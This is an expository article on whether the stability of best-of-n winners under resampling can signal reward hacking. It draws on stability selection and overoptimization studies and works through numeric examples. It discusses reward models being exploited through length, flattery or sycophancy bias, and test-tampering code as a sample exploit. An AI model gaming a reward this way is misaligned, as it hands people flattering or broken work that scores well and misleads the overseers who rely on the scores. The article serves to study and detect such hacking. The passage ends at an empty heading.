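# Resampling stability as a signal that an optimizer is exploiting reward model errors

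## Reward models, best-of-n selection and the proposed signal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response, usually text that a language model wrote in answer to a prompt, a numerical score as a stand-in for human judgment of its quality. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model. In both cases an optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for high scores, ends up with responses that the reward model rates highly. Some of these responses deserve their scores, but others score highly because the reward model made a mistake. Reward hacking means getting a high score through such a mistake rather than through quality.

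Resampling stability is a proposed way to tell such responses apart without asking a human. The method is to rerun the selection under altered conditions and count how often the same response wins. The idea is that a good response should keep winning, while one that depends on a quirk of a single scorer should drop out once the quirk is gone. This is plausible, but winners also change for reasons unrelated to hacking. How strongly a change of winner indicates hacking depends on how reward models learn their scores and how picking the highest score affects their errors.

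### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data are pairwise comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The most common training objective, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

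P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the reward model until this formula gives high probability to the choices people made. If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that judgments will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of judgments will favor the higher-scoring response. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%.

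Only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean the first response is better, and anyone comparing the scores of two reward models has to put them on a common scale first.

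The human comparisons used to train reward models are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy. This kind of disagreement mostly makes the scores less precise. A habit shared by many labelers is worse because it biases the scores. If labelers tend to reward confidence even in wrong answers, the reward model learns to overrate confident answers in general.

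### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Best-of-n, the simplest optimizer, draws n responses to a prompt from a language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, called the winner. It does not change the language model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change it. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so the training maximizes

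average reward − λ × KL(optimized model ‖ starting model),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take responses from the optimized model, ask for each how many times more probable it is there than under the starting model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimized model concentrates on responses that the starting model would rarely give.

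Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses. The standard expression for its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which Eisenstein and colleagues treat as an upper bound. It comes to about 1.4 at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Because the expression depends only on n, two winners from pools of the same size get the same figure even if one is excellent and the other is hacked. A developer can therefore use KL to measure how hard the search has optimized, but not to decide which response to distrust. A test of individual winners would provide that information.

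### Overoptimization

Researchers had seen for years that optimizing too hard against a reward model makes responses worse, but measuring the effect took more human labels than they wanted to pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which generated 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons, optimized against the smaller models, and measured how the gold score changed.

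It rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from selection and the second is the loss that eventually overtakes it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the search out to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. Larger reward models and more comparisons both softened the decline. The stage past the peak, where more optimization raises the score and lowers true quality, is overoptimization.

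The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and a single prompt looks much rougher. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues list the winners that a 12-million-parameter reward model picked as the pool grew:

| n | Winning answer, in short | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
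| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer stayed in first place while the pool grew tenfold, even though it is wrong. The gold model, which stands in for human judgment, can be wrong too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer to the riddle.

The rise and fall also appears when the grading is exact, so it does not depend on one neural network grading another. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used reasoning problems with known answers. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at n = 512. On the harder BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated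 the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and found that the best attainable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset was 500 times the size of their smallest, which increases that square root by about 40%.

Reward hacking can apparently become more common before average performance falls. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a simulated robot choose among candidate actions using a scorer with known errors added. Across all 60 task cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, while an error-free scorer reached 49.8%. A separate analysis examined one error type, using a rule that never chose an action the scorer flagged as unsafe. In that analysis, the number of chosen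 actions that broke a safety constraint rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. This is some reason to diagnose each selected action as well as track the system's average performance.

### The winner's curse

Best-of-n can select an overrated response even without reward hacking. In an auction where all the bidders estimate the value of the same object, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) observes that best-of-n selection works the same way, with the top score going disproportionately to responses that the reward model happened to overrate.

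The size of the effect takes one line. Let true quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward model's error be independent of quality and normal with mean 0 and variance s², and let the score r be their sum. Then

expected quality given score r = r × 1/(1 + s²) = r/(1 + s²).

The rest of the score, r·s²/(1 + s²), is the expected overstatement, the amount by which the score exceeds true quality. Best-of-n selects only by score, so the formula holds for winners too. Suppose that error varies as much as quality (s = 1) and n = 16. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, and scores here have a standard deviation of √2. The typical winner therefore scores 2.50 and has an expected quality of 1.25. Half of its score is error, but it is still well above the average response, so picking it was right.

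In this model a larger n always helps, because expected quality rises in proportion to the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of this sort cannot explain a falling gold score. They attributed the fall mainly to high-scoring responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, and a search for high scores will find the very long answers.

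Ordinary noise can still greatly inflate a selected candidate's measured advantage. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and picked the best rewrite on a small set of test items. They then compared its advantage over the other rewrites on those items with its advantage on different items. With 16 test items, the advantage on different items was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the setting. Their Gaussian model, which is similar to the formula above, predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. The experiment had no learned reward model to exploit, so the gap came from having too few test items.

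An overstated score alone does not distinguish a hacked winner from a sound one. Experimenters need to determine whether the response won because of its quality, which requires something outside the reward model, such as human labels, an exact check or a larger model. Even under pure noise, some responses win without being good. For example, with s = 1, a response that scores 2.50 has roughly a 4% chance of being worse than average.

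### The hypothesis

The proposal can now be put more exactly. Take a winner, change one part of the selection, repeat this many times, and record the winner's selection frequency, the share of runs in which it still comes first. Call the winner unstable if that share is below some chosen threshold. The hypothesis is that hacked winners are unstable more often than sound ones. It splits into separate claims, because there are at least three things one might change:

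- New candidates. The experimenter redraws the competing responses and keeps the reward model. The winner's own score does not move, errors included; it just meets different rivals.
- A changed reward model. The candidates stay and another scorer ranks them, for instance one from an ensemble, a set of reward models whose training differed. Errors peculiar to the original scorer go away, but errors that the scorers share do not.
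- A reworded response or task. The meaning stays and the wording changes, which probes whether the score depended on surface features.

A winner can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, a long answer gets the same bonus whichever candidates it competes against, so it might still win by a wide margin when the other candidates are redrawn.

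The winner can change without any exploitation, for example when good responses are nearly tied. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%, which almost any disturbance can reverse. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can give all the responses nearly equal scores.

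Another explanation is ordinary noise. The winner had a lucky error, as in the Gaussian model, that did not repeat, and the response may still be good. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) illustrates this possibility, since its tests start only from pairs that the reward model ranked correctly and count how often paraphrases and other edits reverse the ranking. The remaining explanation, which the hypothesis depends on, is an exploited error, in which the search found the response because it has a feature that the reward model systematically overrates.

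Conversely, a winner can be stable even when its predicted gain is false. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated, yet none of the gain it predicts for the best option is real. The model has the wrong form, and optimization selects an option in the region where this makes its predictions wrong.

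What would settle the question is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(unstable | hacked) / P(unstable | sound).

The likelihood ratio P(unstable | hacked) / P(unstable | sound) is the factor by which observing instability multiplies the odds of hacking. If the ratio is 1, instability is no evidence of hacking, even when the winner changes dramatically. The corresponding ratio for stability is P(stable | hacked) / P(stable | sound), and the further it is below 1, the more strongly a stable result counts against hacking.

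In a hypothetical set of 1,000 winners, 100 are hacked. The test finds 80 of the hacked winners unstable, along with 360 of the 900 sound ones. The likelihood ratio for an unstable result is therefore 80% over 40%, or 2, which raises the odds of hacking from 1:9 to 2:9. The chance that a winner is hacked rises from 10% to about 18% if it is unstable and falls to a bit under 4% if it is stable.

Studies of detectors often report precision, recall and the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged winners that are hacked, here 80 of 440, or 18%. Recall is the share of hacked winners that the test flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound winners that the test flags, here 40%. Recall divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio. Precision needs careful interpretation because it depends on the base rate. If half of the winners had been hacked, the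 same test would have had a precision of 67%.

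## What stability selection guarantees in statistics

Statisticians already have a rerun-and-count method with a proven error bound, called stability selection. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) introduced it for variable selection, where a researcher has measured many variables and wants to know which ones are related to an outcome. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is how fast a bacterium produces vitamin B2, and the variables are the activity levels of 4,088 genes. With only 115 samples, some genes will track the outcome by chance, much as some responses in a large pool score well by chance.

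A selector is any algorithm that takes data and returns a list of variables. The usual choice in this literature is the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero and so selects the variables whose coefficients are nonzero. The list often changes when the data change slightly, and stability selection uses those changes as information.

### The procedure

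Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2018), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, lay out the steps:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half until it has picked q variables.
3. Repeat with new random halves, typically 100 times.
4. Compute each variable's selection frequency, the share of runs that picked it.
5. Keep the variables whose frequency is at least a threshold t.

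Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a t between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that the results barely depend on the exact value. They tested the method on the vitamin data by scrambling the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real relation between those genes and the outcome. An ordinary Lasso, tuned by its predictions on held-out data, selected 14 scrambled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unscrambled.

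### The bound and its assumptions

Let p be the number of variables and V the number of irrelevant ones, or noise variables, that pass the threshold. The bound is

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2t − 1)p).

With 1,000 variables, 28 picks per run and a threshold of 0.9, it allows just under one false selection on average. It rests on two assumptions:

- The noise variables are exchangeable. In practice, as Hofner and colleagues explain, this means that every noise variable has the same chance of selection.
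- The selector does no worse than random guessing. The ratio of relevant to noise variables among its picks must be at least as high as in the full set.

In the proof, each run selects q of the p variables, so a variable's chance of being selected is q/p on average. If the selector is no worse than guessing, the average for noise variables is at most q/p. Exchangeability gives every noise variable the same chance, so the limit applies to each of them.

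If the data are split into two halves that share no observations, the halves are independent, so a given noise variable is selected on both with probability at most (q/p)². A variable with a selection frequency of 90% is missed on any given half in 10% of splits, so it must be selected on both halves in at least 80% of them. For a selection threshold t, that share is at least 2t − 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average a reaches a level c with probability at most a/c, so a noise variable passes the threshold with probability at most (q/p)²/(2t − 1). Summing over at most p noise variables gives the bound.

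The squaring makes the bound strong. It depends on using two separate halves of the data, because a variable selected by chance in one half has no advantage in the other.

The bound tends to be conservative in simulations. Castel, Zhao and Thoresen (2024), in *Comparison of the LASSO and Integrative LASSO with Penalty Factors (IPF-LASSO) methods*, set it to allow two false selections and tested nine designs, each with independent and with moderately correlated variables. Stability selection chose very few noise variables in either case.

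Stability selection can fail when irrelevant variables correlate strongly with relevant ones. In an example from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, the outcome depends equally on two variables, and a third has no effect but correlates with both. Once each correlation exceeds 0.5, the Lasso always includes the third variable as well. In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated a case with 1,000 variables, of which five were relevant and ten were irrelevant but correlated with the relevant ones. Those ten were selected in 47% of half-samples on average, compared with 56% for the four weaker relevant variables. Resampling the observations doesn't remove the correlations between variables, so the same mistake recurs across runs.

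Nouraie and colleagues removed most of these false selections by adding random noise to the variables' values. At a moderate noise level, the average selection frequency of the ten variables fell from 47% to 9%. The improvement apparently came from the noise's average effect, which is the same as a second penalty on large coefficients, rather than from its randomness. A Lasso with that penalty and no noise also excluded the false variables. The fix therefore worked by changing the selector, where the error was, but the same change sometimes makes selection worse.

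### Complementary pairs

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for real data. In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) introduce a variant of stability selection that doesn't need it. The variant draws the halves in complementary pairs, each consisting of a random half of the data and the observations left out of it. They recommend 50 pairs (100 runs), although the bound holds even for a single pair. They also drop the assumption that the selector does better than guessing.

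What makes this possible is a different definition of a false selection. Shah and Samworth count a variable as a false selection if it passes the threshold even though the selector rarely picks it, meaning with probability at most θ on a random half. The usual θ is q/p, the average selection probability. Then

expected false selections ≤ θ/(2t − 1) × expected number of rarely picked variables in one run.

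With p = 1,000, q = 50 and t = 0.6, stability selection keeps at most a quarter as many of these variables as a single run on half the data does.

Under this definition, the bound no longer concerns irrelevant variables as such. Keeping an irrelevant variable is not an error if the selector picks it most of the time. Hofner and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in their view, a variable so strongly correlated with relevant ones that it gets picked more often than average is hard to regard as noise. That seems fair for genes, where a close correlate of a relevant gene may still point to the right biology. The argument is weak for reward models, because the test is supposed to catch bad responses that win repeatedly.

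### From variables to responses

The procedure translates to best-of-n almost term by term:

| Stability selection | Version for reward models |
|---|---|
| Variables | Candidate responses to one prompt |
| Observations | Human preference comparisons |
| A random half of the observations | A random half of the comparisons |
| Running the selector | Training a reward model on that half and taking its top-scoring response |
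| Picks per run, q | 1 |
| Noise variable | Bad response |

The candidates stay fixed, and only the training data change. A developer would train perhaps 100 reward models, score the same responses with each, and count how often each response gets the highest score.

*Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) analyzes a simplified selector in which every variable has a hidden score for how informative it is. The selector sees the scores with noise added and returns the variable with the highest noisy score. This is the same procedure as best-of-n, except that the hidden score measures real informativeness, so a useless variable can do well only through noise.

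A developer can reduce the compute needed to retrain 100 reward models by keeping the underlying language model fixed and retraining only the small final part that produces the score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers redrew the split of the preference data, retrained the final part, and used it to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They wanted to compare ways of choosing which comparisons to label, and used two other reward models as judges. Counting how often the same response wins from a fixed set of candidates would add little compute to such an experiment.

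Suppose now that there are 64 candidates, that each run picks one winner, and that the threshold is 0.9. The original bound gives

E[V] ≤ 1² / ((2 × 0.9 − 1) × 64) = 1/51.2 ≈ 0.02.

At most one response can win 90% of the runs, so V is either 0 or 1, and the bound is a probability. If the assumptions held, a bad response would become a stable winner on at most about 2% of prompts.

Even then, the chance that a given stable winner is bad could be higher than 2%, because it depends on how many prompts have a stable winner. If half of all prompts had one, up to 4% of those winners could be bad. If only a tenth did, up to 20% could be. This is the usual difference between the expected number of false selections and the false discovery rate, which is the share of selections that are false.

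### Why the 2% does not carry over

The proof requires every bad response to have at most a 1/64 chance of winning a run. This is plausible for ordinary bad responses, such as rambling or half-finished answers, but not for one that exploits a reward model error. A response that gets extra points for length or flattery scores systematically higher than other bad responses, so it is not exchangeable with them. If it wins 95% of the runs, it passes a 90% threshold. The Shah and Samworth bound remains true but doesn't apply to this response, since it covers only responses that rarely win.

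Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured one such advantage by comparing the rewards of responses that agreed with a user's false belief and responses that corrected it. On a nontrivial share of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-n selection can magnify this advantage. By their analysis, it multiplies the probability of a response by n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher. With 64 candidates, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 34 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never selected. The effect on sycophancy therefore depends on how many of the very highest-scoring responses are sycophantic.

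The other assumption, that the selector is no worse than guessing, can also fail. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired correct and incorrect responses. When the incorrect response was longer or more richly formatted, the reward model chose correctly only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Across five training runs, this accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. This consistency doesn't prove that the same pairs went wrong each time, but purely random errors would pull accuracy toward 50%, not below it.

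Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, in which length and formatting predict the response that people chose. A random half of the comparisons contains about the same proportion of these cues as the whole, so resampling doesn't remove the bias. Deliberately changing the weights of individual comparisons did reduce it. Accuracy on the difficult pairs rose to 56.6%, though it fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the style favored the correct response. This looks a lot like the Lasso result above, where changing the source of the error fixed it.

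### What the frequencies converge to

More preference data can make a biased winner look more stable. If 55% of annotators choose the worse of two responses because it sounds more confident, that response gets a majority in about 82% of random samples of 100 judgments and about 99.9% of random samples of 1,000. The larger sample reduces the sampling noise, which was the only reason the better response ever won.

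*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that Bradley-Terry training on unlimited data ranks three or more responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to scoring each response by the average share of annotators who favor it over each of the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the reward model must be flexible enough to represent any set of scores. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each rival with 60% of the votes. Response B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B has the highest Borda count. With enough data, every retrained reward model will put B first, even though most annotators prefer A.

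Whether B is the wrong choice is debatable, since nobody ranks it last. But its perfect selection frequency comes from the training objective and is not evidence of which response is better. A different objective could select another response just as consistently. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes this point about methods for ranking language models, which each converge with enough data, but generally to different targets.

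Annotators' personal biases are less of a problem than the ones they share. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats each annotator's judgment as the response's quality plus a personal bias, and derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that these biases are independent. A habit that many annotators share breaks that assumption. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, that the reward model then learns the error, and that more data does not reliably remove it.

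A fair amount of evidence points to shared biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which human annotators systematically favored longer and more sycophantic answers. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that people chose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Training can also introduce a bias that people do not have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features such as verbosity correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with those of humans. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. If such a bias comes from the training data as a whole, random halves of that data will reproduce it.

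### Winners that depend on one training sample

Stability selection guards against sampling noise, and this part of the idea carries over to reward models. A reward model may overrate a response because a few comparisons in its training set favored something similar. A random half of the training set omits any given comparison half the time, so reward models trained on different halves should often disagree about such a response, and its selection frequency should drop. The test can then flag a response that won because of sampling noise.

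Top rankings can depend on very few comparisons. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by applying a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two in a dataset of 50,000, changed which model ranked first. They searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case rather than the typical effect of random resampling. Still, a random half of the votes omits any two particular votes about a quarter of the time.

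Such a flag needs careful interpretation, partly because the test trains on less data. As Shah and Samworth note, selection frequencies estimate how the selector behaves with half the observations, which can differ from how it behaves with all of them. A reward model trained on half the comparisons will usually be noisier, so some sound winners will look less stable than they are.

Similar answers can also split wins among themselves, a problem that *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) addresses for highly correlated variables. If five of the 64 candidates are paraphrases of the same correct answer, each might win 19% of the runs. None would come near the threshold, although together they would win 95% of the runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can track how often at least one member of a related group gets picked. For responses, this would mean counting wins per answer instead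 of per wording.

*Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2024) shows that picking the most frequent winner can be quite unstable when two different responses are nearly tied. The inflated argmax instead returns every option that a small change in the frequencies could put clearly ahead. In the paper's example, it returns two options for frequencies of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and one for 1/9, 1/9 and 7/9. Its stability guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. But the guarantee holds even if all the options are wrong, so, like the other bounds, it doesn't show whether a returned option is correct.

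A more informative check is to compare the original winner with its replacements. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) does this for a different task, choosing five benchmarks whose results predict a language model's scores on the rest. On one collection of benchmarks, rerunning the selection on random 80% subsamples gave lists with little overlap, but the new lists predicted the scores no worse than the original, so the instability came from having many equally good options. A developer could make the same comparison for responses with a measure of quality from outside the reward model. If the replacements are about as good as the original winner, the change was probably harmless. If they are clearly better, the first reward model had overrated the original winner.

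## Redrawing the candidates

Drawing new candidates and scoring them with the same reward model takes far less compute than retraining the reward model 100 times. However, counting how often the original winner still wins, the most obvious way to use the new draws, is nearly useless for diagnosing reward hacking.

### Why counting wins fails

Suppose a developer scores n candidates and reruns the selection on a random subset of m of them. The scores don't change, so the original winner wins whenever the subset includes it, which has probability m/n. If the subset is half of the pool, every winner has a selection frequency of 50%, whether it is a correct answer, a hacked one or the pick of a scorer that assigns random numbers. Stability selection avoids this problem because it resamples the training data, and a random half of that data can produce a new ranking.

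Redrawing the candidates does little to show whether an optimizer is exploiting reward model errors. Suppose the highest-scoring of n responses is compared with n new responses to the same prompt. All 2n responses come from the same language model, so the highest score is equally likely to fall in either batch, and the original winner loses with probability one half (ignoring ties). This argument doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so the probability is the same for a perfect reward model and a useless one.

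One half is an average, though, and higher-scoring winners survive more often. If a share U of the language model's responses scores below the winner, the winner beats n fresh candidates with probability U^n. A hacked winner and a sound winner with the same U are therefore equally stable. If hacked winners tend to score higher than sound ones, as they would with a strong exploit, they survive more often, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

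### The kind of response that wins

Redrawing the candidates reveals more if the developer counts how often each kind of response wins, for example by grouping responses by final answer or by whether the code tampers with the tests.

Suppose that 1% of a language model's responses contain an exploit, and that these always outscore honest responses. The winner from a pool of n responses is then an exploit with probability P = 1 − 0.99^n. Two independently drawn pools produce the same kind of winner with probability P² + (1 − P)². If a winner counts as unstable when a second pool produces the other kind, an exploit is unstable with probability 1 − P and an honest winner with probability P, so the likelihood ratio of exploit to honest given instability is (1 − P)/P.

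| n | Exploit wins | Two draws agree on the kind | Likelihood ratio for instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 75% | 5.7 |
| 64 | 47% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 256 | 92% | 86% | 0.08 |

At n = 16, an exploit that wins one draw usually loses the next, so instability is fairly good evidence of hacking. At n = 64, instability is almost no evidence of hacking. At n = 256, nearly every draw contains an exploit, and an unstable winner is probably an honest response that won by chance.

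The result also depends on whether the original response stays in the pool. At n = 16, a hacked winner beats 16 fresh candidates 93% of the time, because only a higher-scoring exploit can displace it. An honest winner beats them 43% of the time. The same hacked response therefore looks very stable if the developer keeps it in the pool and very unstable if they draw a new pool without it.

Even at small n, redrawing shows that a kind of response is rare and scores highly, but not whether the score is justified, so the developer needs some other way to tell which kind is bad. Suppose the rare response were not an exploit but the correct solution to a hard problem, which the language model solves once in 100 attempts and the reward model recognizes. All the figures would be the same, but the unstable winner would be the correct response.

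Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an exact example with five possible outputs. Output a makes up 50% of samples and has a true reward of 0. Outputs b and c make up 30% and 16%, with true rewards of 0.5 and 0.9. The last two are rare: d (3.5%) has a true reward of 0.4 and e (0.5%) only 0.1. The flawed scorer ranks the outputs in alphabetical order, with e at the top. Average true reward peaks near 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. The same probabilities also determine how often two draws return the same output:

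| n | Most frequent winner | Average true reward | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (50%) | 0.31 | 37% |
| 8 | c (55%) | 0.68 | 39% |
| 64 | d (65%) | 0.35 | 51% |
| 512 | e (92%) | 0.12 | 86% |

Agreement is low at the n where quality peaks and high once n is large enough that the search almost always finds the worst exploit. A developer who increased n until the winner stopped changing would end up with output e.

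An exploit that appears often in the samples doesn't go through an unstable phase. Wahi also tries a scorer that gives its top score to *a*, the worthless output that makes up half of all samples. With only four candidates, *a* wins 94% of draws, and average true reward drops from 0.31 to about 0.05.

### The gap to the runner-up

The winner's margin might be more informative than its identity. If an exploit adds a large bonus to the score, a winner that uses it should beat the runner-up by a wide margin.

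Such a gap needs a scale because, as Razin and colleagues point out, the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A sensible unit is the standard deviation of the scores for one language model's responses to the prompt. With 16 normally distributed scores, the top two differ by about 0.48 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 3 standard deviations would be striking.

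In the 1% example, the exploit's bonus shows up in the gap only if the pool contains exactly one exploit. This is true of 93% of exploit wins at n = 16 but only 21% at n = 256, where a second exploit usually takes second place, so small pools are better for this check. A large gap is a good reason to inspect a response but doesn't prove hacking, since a pool with one correct answer and 15 wrong ones can produce the same gap.

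### Measuring quality as n grows

Redrawing becomes a real test when something other than the reward model scores the winners. In one of the robot tasks studied by Khattar and colleagues, the robot had to place a frying pan, and the scorer's predictions of object positions had random errors of about 10 cm. Raising n from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, but an error-free simulator scored the same actions at 0.004 for n = 5 and −0.001 for n = 75. The robot almost never completed the task with the faulty scorer, while its success rate reached 100% with an error-free one. Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it shows the effect clearly, and each setting had only ten episodes.

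As n grew, the number of unsafe choices that the scorer had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when its simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 16 to 42 when the arm responded too strongly. Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the scorer's predictions can filter out these choices. That includes any rule that redraws candidates and uses only their scores.

Khalaf and colleagues analyze when quality rises and then falls. They write true quality as a function q(u) of a response's score percentile u. Weighting it by the factor n·u^(n−1), by which best-of-n changes a response's probability, gives

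average true quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Their conditions concern how quality, q, changes with the score at the low and high ends of the score range. Adding candidates keeps improving quality if q rises with the score at both ends, and keeps reducing it if q falls at both. If q rises among low-scoring responses and falls among the highest-scoring ones, adding candidates produces the usual hacking curve, in which quality rises and then falls. In the reverse case, quality falls before it recovers.

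In the toy example, q(u) is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), which peaks at about the 92nd percentile. Average quality, scaled so that the best possible is 1, is 0.19 for a single response, 0.68 at n = 12, 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. The reward model is right over most of the range, but a large search returns responses almost entirely from the part where it is wrong.

Their theorem, that average quality has at most one turning point in n for any bounded q, is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. The average is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem holds if q itself changes direction at most once. Even then, the turning point may lie below n = 1, in which case drawing a second candidate already lowers average quality. A measured decline therefore shows that the reward model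 is overrating responses at that level of search, but not whether average quality keeps falling at a much larger n.

### Predicting the decline from scores alone

True quality is expensive to measure, so it would help to predict the decline from the scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. At small n the means matter most. At large n the more widely spread group wins, because its maximum grows faster. Hacking therefore occurs when correct responses score higher on average (μc > μw) but incorrect ones vary more (σw > σc). The two maxima draw level at roughly

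n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the means differ by 2 instead, n* is about 3,000. Small errors in the estimates can therefore greatly change the predicted turning point.

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used a dataset with 10,000 responses to each problem, covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They simulated best-of-n 1,000 times at each pool size. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had larger variance, as the hacking condition requires.

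They also derived a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores seen so far and assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct responses. Sampling stops once the pool reaches the estimated n*, but never before 32 candidates. For a reward model especially prone to hacking, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where hacking occurred and used fewer samples. It brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising with n.

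The rule seems to get around the problem that quality cannot be determined from scores, but it depends on the assumption that correct responses have the higher mean score. If incorrect responses have the higher mean, the widely spread group contains the correct ones, and the rule stops the search just as they start to get the highest scores. Yano and colleagues found this kind of mix-up to be rare with the reward models they tested. They leave to future work the case where incorrect answers score higher on average, which is the case a developer would worry about with a systematic exploit.

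### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

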